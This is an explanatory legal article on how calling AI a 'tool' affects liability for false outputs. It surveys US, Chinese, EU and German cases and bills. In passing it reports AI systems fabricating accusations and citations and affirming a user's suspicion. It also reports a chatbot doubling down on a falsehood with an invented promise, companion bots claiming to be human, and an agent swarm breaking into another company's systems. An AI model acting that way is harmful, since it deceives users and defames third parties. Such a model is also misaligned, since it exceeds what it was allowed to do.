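# How calling AI a tool affects liability and safety duties for false outputs

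## What it means to call an AI system a tool

Calling an AI system a tool describes it as an instrument that someone uses. Companies and their lawyers often draw conclusions from this description about who is responsible when the system gets something wrong. This inference, the tool framing, matters most for false outputs, which are untrue statements that an AI system produces, including the invented facts and sources known as hallucinations.

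On 3 May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT instead described a suit against the radio host Mark Walters for defrauding the group and embezzling its funds. No such suit existed. Riehl, an old friend of Walters, soon confirmed the mistake, but a bank clerk or a prospective employer might not have. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

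Several parties could be held responsible for a statement like this. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the AI system and decides how it behaves. A deployer is a business or public body that uses a developer's system for its own customers or staff, such as a bank that builds a chatbot into its vetting of applicants. The user types the prompt, receives the output and may pass it on. Nobody may be held responsible if no one legally counts as the speaker, or if the speaker did nothing wrong. The person whom the chatbot accused is an affected third party, who neither used the system nor agreed to its terms.

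One company can fill more than one of these roles, and the labels vary. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) separates the developer from the "provider" that offers the model to the public, while the European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for both.

### Pen, compass or telephone line

If a chatbot is a tool like a pen, which adds nothing to what its owner writes, then the user is the author and is responsible for the text. OpenAI argued this early in Walters's case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) described ChatGPT as a drafting tool that no more "published" anything to Riehl than a word processor's spellchecker would have. The memorandum cited the terms of use, which gave users ownership of their outputs and required a human to take "ultimate responsibility" for whatever they published.

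The comparison works well for what a user does with a text afterwards, but less well for the content. A spellchecker corrects words that its user has already chosen, whereas Riehl supplied a web address and a series of requests, and the model produced the accusation of embezzlement. The Georgia court never gave a reasoned answer on this point. It denied OpenAI's motion in January 2024 (Knowing Machines, *Walters v. OpenAI*, 2024), without explanation according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. When OpenAI asked for judgment again after the exchange of evidence, it relied on three other grounds.

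A tool can supply content. A compass, for example, reports a direction that a sailor acts on. If a design flaw makes the needle point the wrong way, the maker is responsible. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson describes the traditional division, in which manufacturers are responsible for defects and users for harm caused by their own careless use. Dickinson applies the same approach to false statements about people. Under this approach, a developer would be liable if a design defect caused a defamatory output, or if the developer learned of the output and kept publishing it when it could have corrected the error. Dickinson opposes new laws written specifically for AI, and so has a stake in showing that existing laws cover these cases. Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's words count as a product.

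The word "tool" can also suggest a neutral conduit, like a telephone line. A telephone company is not liable for slander spoken over its lines, because the words belong to the callers. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services similar protection for material that other people supply. The London lawyer Nataly Tedone notes in *AI one year on* (2026) that English courts have also had to consider whether search engines, website operators and social media companies are responsible for other people's words. Who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement remains an open question in England.

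The conduit reading works only if someone else supplied the words. That is true when a chatbot repeats a defamatory web page, but in Walters's case no one had ever written the accusation. Even when others supplied the words, a service may still be liable for its own design. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that Section 230 arguments will meet this limit in AI cases. It bases this on recent trials in which juries in New Mexico and California judged how Meta had built its platforms, not what particular users had posted.

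A defendant could take one denial from each comparison and argue that the user did not intend the accusation, the developer did not know of it, and software does not speak. Together, these denials would mean that a false accusation against an innocent person had no author. OpenAI came close to this argument in its 2023 motion, which referred to statements that ChatGPT "made", with the qualification "to the extent software 'makes' statements at all".

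### One word, two results

A later lawsuit shows that calling an AI system a tool settles little by itself. Graciela Dela Torre settled a dispute with the insurer Nippon Life over disability benefits in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. Nippon alleges, according to Daniel Kalish's summary in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026), that she uploaded the lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that ChatGPT replied that he had. She allegedly then dismissed her lawyers and made more than 60 court filings with ChatGPT's help, including one fabricated citation.

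In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI under Illinois law for interference with a contract, practising law without a licence, and abuse of process (Nippon Life, 2026). OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the claims. It called ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, and argued that Dela Torre was entitled to use it and that the quality of her arguments was a question of her own actions. This argument likens ChatGPT to a pen, whose user is responsible for what is written with it. Nippon replied that under traditional product liability law OpenAI "is responsible for that tool", as a maker is for a compass. Nippon could argue this without disputing that ChatGPT is a tool.

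Nippon's reply also has a gap, since none of its three claims is for product liability. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that this should be a product liability case because the underlying failure lay in what OpenAI designed the system to do, not in any particular hallucination. The court had not yet ruled when Kalish wrote in October 2026.

### Why language models state falsehoods

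Whether a chatbot is more like a pen or a compass depends partly on how the false statement came about. Sadeddine and colleagues define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model assigns a likelihood to each word that might come next, and a chatbot composes its reply by repeating that step. Developers set the likelihoods by training the model on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. They then adjust them, often using human ratings of the model's answers, which makes accurate answers more likely. But the step that picks the next word does not check whether the finished sentence is true, and a false sentence can be as probable as a true one.

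Riehl's afternoon with ChatGPT came close to a controlled test of how it responds with and without a source text. He first pasted sections of the real complaint into the chat, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and gave it only the web address of the same document. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection and little information about events after 2021. It first replied that it could not open the link, but Riehl kept asking, and eventually it described a made-up lawsuit. OpenAI told the court that when Riehl and Walters repeated the request the next day, ChatGPT described a different suit with different parties. Most likely, the model could fluently reproduce the familiar form of a legal complaint but had no facts to put into it.

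Most chatbots can now look things up. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, fetches documents that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt for the model to base its answer on. This automates what Riehl did when he pasted in the complaint. It makes errors caused by having no source rarer, but other errors remain. Sadeddine and colleagues cite cases in which models with web access attributed invented answers to real sources, or invented the sources too. OpenAI's expert in Walters's case, Christopher Jules White, accepted that all the major models of the time could contradict text they had been given, and called it "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every such error. White was a paid witness for the defence, though Walters offered no evidence to the contrary.

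A developer can use these facts to argue that some falsehoods are unavoidable given the state of the art, but a claimant can reply that the developer chose to let the system continue after it had rightly refused several times.

### The legal routes, by kind of harm

People usually sue for bodily injury in negligence, which makes a person liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over such an injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Negligence also covers property damage, but courts are slower to apply it to purely financial loss.

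Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. It typically applies to defective products, and in its pure form to manufacturing defects, where one item was made incorrectly. A false output looks more like a design defect, a flaw in how the maker planned the product. For design defects, Dickinson explains, American law has moved back towards negligence, and the injured person generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. The difference between strict liability and negligence mattered in the Georgia case, where Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was careless in itself. The judge answered that such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", in a passage that the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

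Defamation law protects reputation. OpenAI told the Georgia court that a claimant must show a false statement of fact, its publication to a third party, the required degree of fault, and an entitlement to damages. "Publication" means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject, so a private chat with a single user may qualify. If the chatbot is like a pen and the user is the author, however, the chatbot has not communicated the statement to anyone, and the publication element is not met.

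Liability for lost money is harder to assign. Between a developer and its users, it is largely governed by contract terms, which usually include a disclaimer that outputs may be wrong or that the company accepts no responsibility for them. Those terms cannot by themselves waive the rights of an outsider who never agreed to them. Nippon Life, which is claiming $10.3 million, therefore relied on the law on interference with contracts. That claim requires knowledge and intent, and OpenAI answered that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have" them. Nippon instead attributed the intent to OpenAI, based on how the company trained the model.

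Compensation also does little to stop a system from repeating a falsehood. For that, a claimant can ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* lists a permanent injunction among the remedies the insurer wants. An injunction has to name somebody who can carry it out, and only the developer, or sometimes a deployer, can change how the system behaves.

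### Tool in court, expert and colleague in the market

People often call ChatGPT a tool without meaning anything legal by it, but litigants use the word to make a legal argument. OpenAI, the defendant in both cases, describes its systems very differently when it is selling them. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented GPT-5 to journalists in August 2025, he said that it "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). Nine months later, the company told the court in Chicago that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill".

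The contrast is sharper in OpenAI's marketing to businesses. Announcing Frontier, a platform for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), OpenAI (2026) described "AI coworkers" that companies could "hire", with onboarding, feedback and an identity of their own, and that would become "dependable teammates". OpenAI also wrote that businesses "don't just need better tools", although in the same announcement an executive of the insurer State Farm, one of the first customers, praised the partnership for giving its staff "better tools".

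Nippon has tried to use this kind of language as evidence. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths" to reach a goal. Kalish reports that Nippon put this description before the court to contradict the view of ChatGPT as a program that merely predicts words.

How much this proves is open to doubt. Altman was describing an impression, agents in a security test are not the chatbot that Dela Torre consulted, and a machine can be both a word predictor and very good at law. Praising a product also doesn't make it a person. But the marketing does affect which tool is the right comparison. A compass is closer than a pen, which no one advertises as an expert on its owner's subject. Compass makers do advertise accuracy, and a customer who relies on that claim has a better case for holding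 the maker responsible when the needle is wrong. The advertising also bears on whether a reasonable reader would take an output as fact, despite any warning in the small print.

A judge, regulator or drafter therefore has to answer narrower questions than whether the system is a tool. The first is whether the law treats it as a product, a service or information. The next are whose statement the output was and whether anyone was at fault, which includes whether a better design or a refusal to answer would have avoided the falsehood. The remaining questions are what a disclaimer changes, how responsibility is divided among user, deployer and developer, and who is responsible when an agent acts without human review. These questions all concern harm that has already happened. A legislator can also set duties of truthfulness in advance, and must then decide whether calling the system a tool should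 weaken those duties as it does more of its work alone.

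## Deciding whether the system is a product, a service or information

How the law classifies an AI system usually determines what an injured person has to prove. If the system is treated as a product, its maker can face strict liability, and the claimant has to show that a defect caused harm. If the system is treated as a service, or its output as information, the claimant usually has to prove fault as well. Fault is harder to prove because an outsider seldom knows how the developer trained and tested the model.

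In American design-defect cases the gap is narrower, because the claimant generally has to show a reasonable alternative design anyway. But classifying the system as a product has other consequences. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists claims for missing warnings, punitive damages against makers who knew of a danger and did not disclose it, and possible oversight by the federal agency that coordinates product recalls. Software companies mostly avoided these consequences for decades. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that courts treated software as a service and decided disputes under the contract terms that users had accepted.

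### Mushrooms, air charts and horseradish

Courts dealt with false information in products long before chatbots. In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts in the United States relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled for Putnam.

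In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) wrote for the court that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not. He accepted that strict liability might hold back some innovation in goods, but he thought the harm would be much greater for words, because people might stop writing about anything that could lead to an injury. The claimants proposed a narrower rule that would cover only instruction books for dangerous activities. The court refused because it saw no firm line between a book on exercising properly and one on living a good life.

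The claimants did better when they compared the mushroom guide to the charts pilots use, which several courts had already held to be products. In one of those cases, from the same appeals court (Beezer, 1985), the families of a crew sued the chart company Jeppesen after an aircraft hit a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing all six people on board. Sneed did not question these rulings. He wrote that "aeronautical charts are highly technical tools" and that the best analogy was a compass. Another analogy, he thought, might be software that fails to produce the result it was designed for. But he likened the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass.

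So in *Winter* the comparison with a tool supported strict liability. A developer that calls its chatbot a tool to shift responsibility to the user is using the word this court applied to things whose makers are liable without fault. A footnote in the opinion makes the comparison even more awkward for developers. In it, Sneed explained that a compass manufacturer can be liable not only if the compass explodes in its owner's hand, but also if it malfunctions and leads the owner over a cliff. False outputs likewise cause physical harm through someone's reliance on them.

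It is unclear how much weight the software remark can bear, because it is a single sentence that the court did not need in order to decide the case, and in 1991 nobody had in mind a program that writes answers to medical questions. The chart cases offer a more specific lesson. A chartmaker could traditionally defend itself by showing that it had reproduced the government's data correctly. *Exploitation of Intellectual Property by Electronic Chartmakers* warns that once a chart is a product, this defence may fail if the chart's scale, graphics or symbols misled the navigator. A developer whose chatbot faithfully repeats a source but presents it misleadingly could face the same argument.

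*Winter* also shows that claimants may have few claims left once a court decides that the harmful thing was information. The claimants also argued negligence, but the court held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books, or to warn readers that it has not checked. The court left open the possibility that a publisher could take on such a duty. Sneed cited the example of the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which had examined a product, given it a guarantee seal and then had to answer for the defect. A developer that vouches for the accuracy of its system is closer to the magazine's position than to Putnam's.

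The European Union's highest court reached a similar result thirty years later. On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the newspaper company, Krone-Verlag, under the EU's 1985 product liability directive.

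The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) rejected strict liability for advice printed in a newspaper. Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a court has to judge this from the product's own characteristics. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only the medium that carried it. The publisher, the printer and the columnist were therefore not strictly liable, although the reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

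Both courts separated a container from its contents. This is easy for printed matter, because an inspector can test whether a newspaper's ink is poisonous without reading the text. It is harder for a chatbot, because the software's function is to produce answers, and nobody can tell whether it works without reading some of them.

### *Garcia* and the line between app and expression

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a federal trial court, applied the distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character A.I., an app whose "Characters" imitate fictional people, celebrities and others. The defendants, who included Google, asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's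 allegations are true and decides only whether the claims can go ahead.

The defendants mainly argued that the chatbots' output was speech, which users had a First Amendment right to receive. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but in May 2025 she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but did not explain how it resembled them. Games communicate ideas through characters and plot, and a social media company can express a view through the posts it removes. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide what to remove.

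The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Conway left the question open, and the defendants could have returned to it with better arguments. The answer would also affect liability for false outputs, since the court in *Winter* relied on the First Amendment when it refused to hold a publisher liable for a book's errors.

The defendants also argued that Character A.I. was a service. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, information or words as products. But she cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the ride-hailing company's app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed.

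Some of the allegations in Garcia's complaint concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its Characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that Character A.I. was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

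No higher court reviewed that line. Conway refused the defendants permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms on 7 January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits. *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's ruling on untested allegations. When the ruling came out, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that interim wins like this might give claimants false hope.

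### Is a false answer a design defect or content?

Most of the faults that Conway classed as design faults, such as the missing age check, would have been faults even if every sentence on the app had been true. It is harder to tell whether a false answer is a design fault.

The argument for treating a chatbot's output as information is that it harms people when they read it and believe it. By his own account, the Florida pastor was hurt because he believed ChatGPT's medical advice and delayed treatment. The mushroom hunters were also hurt by believing what they read. If the pastor's complaint is only that a particular statement was wrong, it is a complaint about information, and *Winter*, *Krone* and the exception in *Garcia* all point against strict liability.

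Claimants have begun to describe false outputs as features of the product itself. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, which the gunman allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. Her complaint, as Rinkerman summarises it, says that ChatGPT is a product with inherent hazards, including false or fabricated outputs "that appear authoritative" and a presentation that foreseeably leads users to rely on them. These are allegations in a case about violence, not a ruling about hallucinations, but they show how a lawyer can treat a falsehood as a product hazard rather than as information by suing over the system's tendency to produce it.

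If an output counts as design whenever the design made it possible, as Conway's reasoning suggests, then every chatbot output counts, because all of a chatbot's words come from its training and settings. The exception for ideas and expression would then cover nothing. A court that wants to keep the exception needs a stricter test. It could ask whether the claimant can describe the fault without pointing to the particular false sentence. "It gave the wrong date" fails that test, while "It describes documents that it has just said it cannot open" passes, and so might a tendency to agree with whatever the user suspects. Some falsehoods follow more directly from the design. Garcia alleged that many Characters insisted they were real people when asked, and a company that builds a character to seem human would struggle to call that a stray error.

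The test favours claimants who can show a pattern of mistakes, but someone harmed by a single unexplained mistake would still have to prove fault.

The purpose for which a company sells the system should also count, because a system with a more specific promised function is more like a compass. *Winter* mentioned software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed. A program sold to calculate drug doses is designed for one result, so a wrong dose resembles a wrong altitude on a chart. A general chatbot has no single intended result. It writes fiction and drafts letters as well as answering factual questions, and an invented lawsuit would be a good output for a novelist.

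The caution in *Winter* still has some merit. Making a chatbot's developer pay damages doesn't discourage authors from writing, but strict liability for every false sentence might lead the developer to stop its system from discussing medicine or law at all, and users would lose true answers along with false ones. That seems a better reason to limit strict liability than the idea that a chatbot is a kind of book.

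American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or information. California's courts have grouped a set of suits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", and McWaters and Stubblefield take this as a sign that judges are open to the argument that ChatGPT is a product. The title is weak evidence because it reflects what the claimants pleaded. Earlier rulings on social media conflict. Some judges treated the platforms as services, while others treated particular features as products.

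### The campus that did not exist

A Chinese court has ruled directly on a hallucination. On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* instead reports that the chatbot gave the wrong location for a real campus, and adds that Liang was asking on behalf of a sibling. When Liang objected, the chatbot generated a reply that affirmed its answer and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was false. After he pasted in admissions information from the university's website, its reply acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes.

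The plaintiff sued for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim and published the case on 29 December 2025, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Neither side appealed. Song and Wu (2026) give the fullest account in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, written for the newspaper of China's court system.

The court first decided that the promise bound nobody. An AI system is not a person under Chinese civil law, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company might have been bound if it had used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intentions, but the court found no sign that it had. The company also had not indicated that it would stand by what the model generated. The court thought that neither general opinion nor business custom yet gave a user good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer of money.

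The judges next considered whether strict liability applied. They held that the chatbot was a service under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, not a product under the country's product quality law, and gave four reasons. First, a general chatbot has no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. Second, the information it generates is not usually highly dangerous. Third, its provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control its output. Fourth, strict liability might overburden providers and hold back the industry.

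Not all of these reasons apply equally well in other countries. The lack of an inspection standard does distinguish a chatbot from a kettle, but accuracy tests exist and a court could use them. The argument from control can also support strict liability, because a company that cannot foresee what its product will do has still chosen to release it, and strict liability exists partly for harms that careful makers fail to prevent. The last reason is industrial policy, which another country may weigh differently.

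After choosing the fault standard, the court set out the provider's duties of care. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and it must warn a user directly at the moment when their major interests are at stake. It must also use industry-standard technical measures, such as retrieval-augmented generation, to make answers more accurate.

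Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case for the same newspaper, explained that the duty on illegal content is a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault as soon as such content appears. The duty on accuracy requires only reasonable efforts, but it can become more demanding. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court expected more from services in areas such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

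The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval. The court found no fault. Liang would have lost even if it had found fault. He said that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and had put him to the expense of checking it and going to court, but he offered no evidence of any loss. The judges also found that the error, which Liang had caught himself during the conversation, had not materially affected his decision about where to apply.

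The ruling is therefore a weaker test than its fame suggests. The claim was purely financial, with no proven loss, and CTILS points out that the ruling leaves open what a court would require if a hallucination contributed to a death or psychological harm. The court's reasoning on products went further than the facts needed, but other Chinese courts may still follow it.

In a comment published with the newspaper's account, the head of the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division called generative AI an "auxiliary tool" for looking up information. The judge wrote that users should check what it tells them and not treat it as an authority or let it decide for them. Sneed had used the word "tool" for objects he thought users were entitled to trust more, ones so dependable that their makers are held responsible when they fail.

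### Software becomes a product in the European Union

European legislators have settled part of the question by statute. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces the one that the Austrian newspaper reader relied on. The old directive applied only to movable goods, as the case note *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered* points out. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The rules apply whether a customer installs the software or uses it over the internet, so a company cannot avoid them by offering its chatbot as an online service. It also cannot exclude them by contract.

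The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, unless the company shows otherwise. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, while it still controls the software.

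The directive's preamble, however, states that information is not a product and that the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. This preserves the result in *Krone* for a newspaper's website, but its effect on chatbots is much less clear. A developer can argue that an answer on a screen is information, like a page of an e-book. A claimant can reply that an e-book's text exists before anyone opens it, whereas a chatbot's answer is the behaviour of the software, and that software which gives dangerous medical instructions lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

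The claimant's reading looks better for software with a specific safety function, because otherwise including AI systems would achieve little for programs that output text. For a general chatbot that gets a fact wrong, either reading is arguable. No court has yet been able to choose between them, because the new rules cover only products put into circulation after 8 December 2026, as Hogan Lovells notes in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. Parties will probably dispute which directive governs chatbots released earlier and updated every few weeks.

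Even on the claimant's reading, the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, people can now claim for property damage of any amount, whereas the old rules excluded the first 500 euros. Consumers can also claim for lost data, as Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

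Damage to reputation is not on the list, and the preamble excludes purely financial loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property. Earnings lost because of an injury can still count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that handle a customer's money. A business that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's savings.

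Most lawsuits over false outputs would therefore fail at this step, however the court decided the information question. Mark Walters complained of damage to his reputation, and Liang claimed the cost of a lost opportunity. Nippon Life wants its legal expenses back, but it is a company, and only natural persons can claim under the directive. The directive does cover harm like the Florida pastor's embolism. A person whom a chatbot falsely accused might claim for psychological harm, supported by a doctor's diagnosis, but would still have to persuade the court that the accusation was a defect in the software and not information.

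American law has a similar gap. In *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, a man who had lost money because of errors in car repair books argued before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit that the books were products. The judges did not need to decide whether they were, because California does not allow strict liability for economic loss alone. Such limits exist partly because a false statement can cost money to anyone who hears it, while a physical defect injures the people near it. Harm to reputation falls under defamation law instead.

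EU countries and Northern Ireland must bring the directive into their law by 9 December 2026, as CMS notes in *Transposition Time*. Not all of them will be ready. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by late summer, and twelve other countries had prepared drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with Member State transposition* (2026). In Germany the new law covers apps and AI systems from the deadline. Austria, where *Krone* began, closed consultation on its draft on 12 November, and Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. The delay could hurt claimants there, because a directive binds governments but does not by itself create duties for private companies. Until Austria passes its law, an injured person will have to rely on the old statute, which judges must read in line with the new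 rules as far as possible.

### Proposals in the United States Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would create one by applying traditional product liability standards to AI developers and allowing claims for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Deployers who misuse a system could also be liable. Individuals, groups of claimants, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could all sue in federal court, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Under the bill, claimants would not have to argue that an AI system is a product, but they would still have to show what was wrong with it.

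A rival bill, the RISE Act, treats AI as a tool and leaves the professionals who use it responsible for checking its output. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors that arise when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided that the developers publish specified information about how the systems work and where they fail. That arrangement makes some sense for a doctor, who is trained to spot a bad answer and could lose a licence for acting on one. It would not help decide a case like Liang's, in which the user was an ordinary member of the public.

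The AI LEAD Act was still a proposal in February 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the meantime, American claimants depend on state law and on how each judge reads cases like *Winter* and *Garcia*.

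## Deciding whose statement a false output is

Product liability law doesn't cover most damage to reputation, so a person whom a chatbot has falsely accused usually has to sue over the statement itself and identify who made it. A company has much more legal responsibility for a statement it makes than for one it passes on. A newspaper is liable for the articles it prints, while a search engine that links to them usually isn't, or becomes liable only after someone has complained. If a court decides that an AI system's output consists of other people's words, the company may never have to show that it was careful or that the output was true.

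Legislators and courts developed these protections for services that carry text from human authors. A language model can combine several web pages into an accusation that appears on none of them. A court then has to attribute the words to the company or the user, or accept that they have no author. A German court considered these options in May 2026.

### Google's AI overviews in Munich

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for "Verlagshaus24", a trade name of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggests that word to anyone who types the name. Above the usual links, Google showed an "AI overview", a summary that a language model writes from the search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and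 frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do. A search six days later produced a similar text.

Both overviews linked the publisher to companies it had no connection to. They cited a law firm's article, but the article did not mention the publisher.

The publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond, which sells books and magazines on technology and history, complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A later version of the overview contained a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. By then the two publishers had gone to court for an interim injunction, a temporary order that protects a claimant until a full trial.

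Under German law, people and companies can demand that others stop interfering with their reputation. Munich Regional Court I (2026) explained that this claim depends on whether the defendant interferes directly or indirectly, not on fault. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm that someone else causes. A search engine that merely lists a harmful page is an indirect interferer and has to act only when it learns of an obvious violation.

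Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because its search engine automatically displayed third parties' information and it had not adopted that information as its own. It also argued that the complaints had not shown an obvious violation, and that some of the allegations had a basis in reviews by customers who said they had paid for subscriptions and not received them.

The Munich court had to decide whether Google had made the content of the overviews its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user would think the company had taken responsibility for it. Under earlier case law, judges should be cautious about finding this, but the court still found that the overviews were Google's own statements.

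The judges first considered the output's wording and structure. The AI had answered "Yes" to a question about fraud, which a list of links does not do. It had also divided the material into a summary, a list of warning signs and a set of recommendations, which none of the linked pages did. The judges put the most weight on the claims that appeared in no source. No linked page connected the publishers with the companies in question or alleged that they kept changing their names. The judges also relied on Google's control over the AI, since Google had introduced it and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

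The argument from control is weaker than the others, because a company can influence an algorithm without knowing what it will write next. In the case of the non-existent campus, the Chinese court treated developers' limited control over outputs as a reason not to hold them strictly liable. The Munich court was comparing Google with the owners of the linked websites, who had no influence over the overview. That comparison favours the website owners, but it would be less helpful in a case where a user had deliberately steered a chatbot towards a particular falsehood.

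### The earlier rulings on search results and autocomplete

Both sides cited two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 it had held that a search engine need not check web pages before listing them. The court reasoned that a general duty to check would threaten the existence of search engines, which people need to make sensible use of the internet. It added that the operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it can seldom find out whether an allegation is true.

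The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to an AI overview. Google could compare the overview with the pages underneath it without contacting anyone. Search would also work without overviews, because the links already make the mass of data manageable. Google said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines, but offered no evidence.

The 2013 autocomplete decision was a closer precedent, because Google's own program had produced the harmful word combinations from users' searches. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was in principle responsible for these suggestions as its own content, but generally had to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich court distinguished overviews from autocomplete on the ground that autocomplete suggests a question, while an overview formulates an answer.

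A search suggestion that pairs a publisher's name with "scam" shows a reader at most that other people have searched for the two together, whereas the overview said that the suspicion was correct. This difference may not determine when Google must act, however, because the 2013 limit was based on what an operator can reasonably prevent, and Google could argue that it cannot check every overview before showing it.

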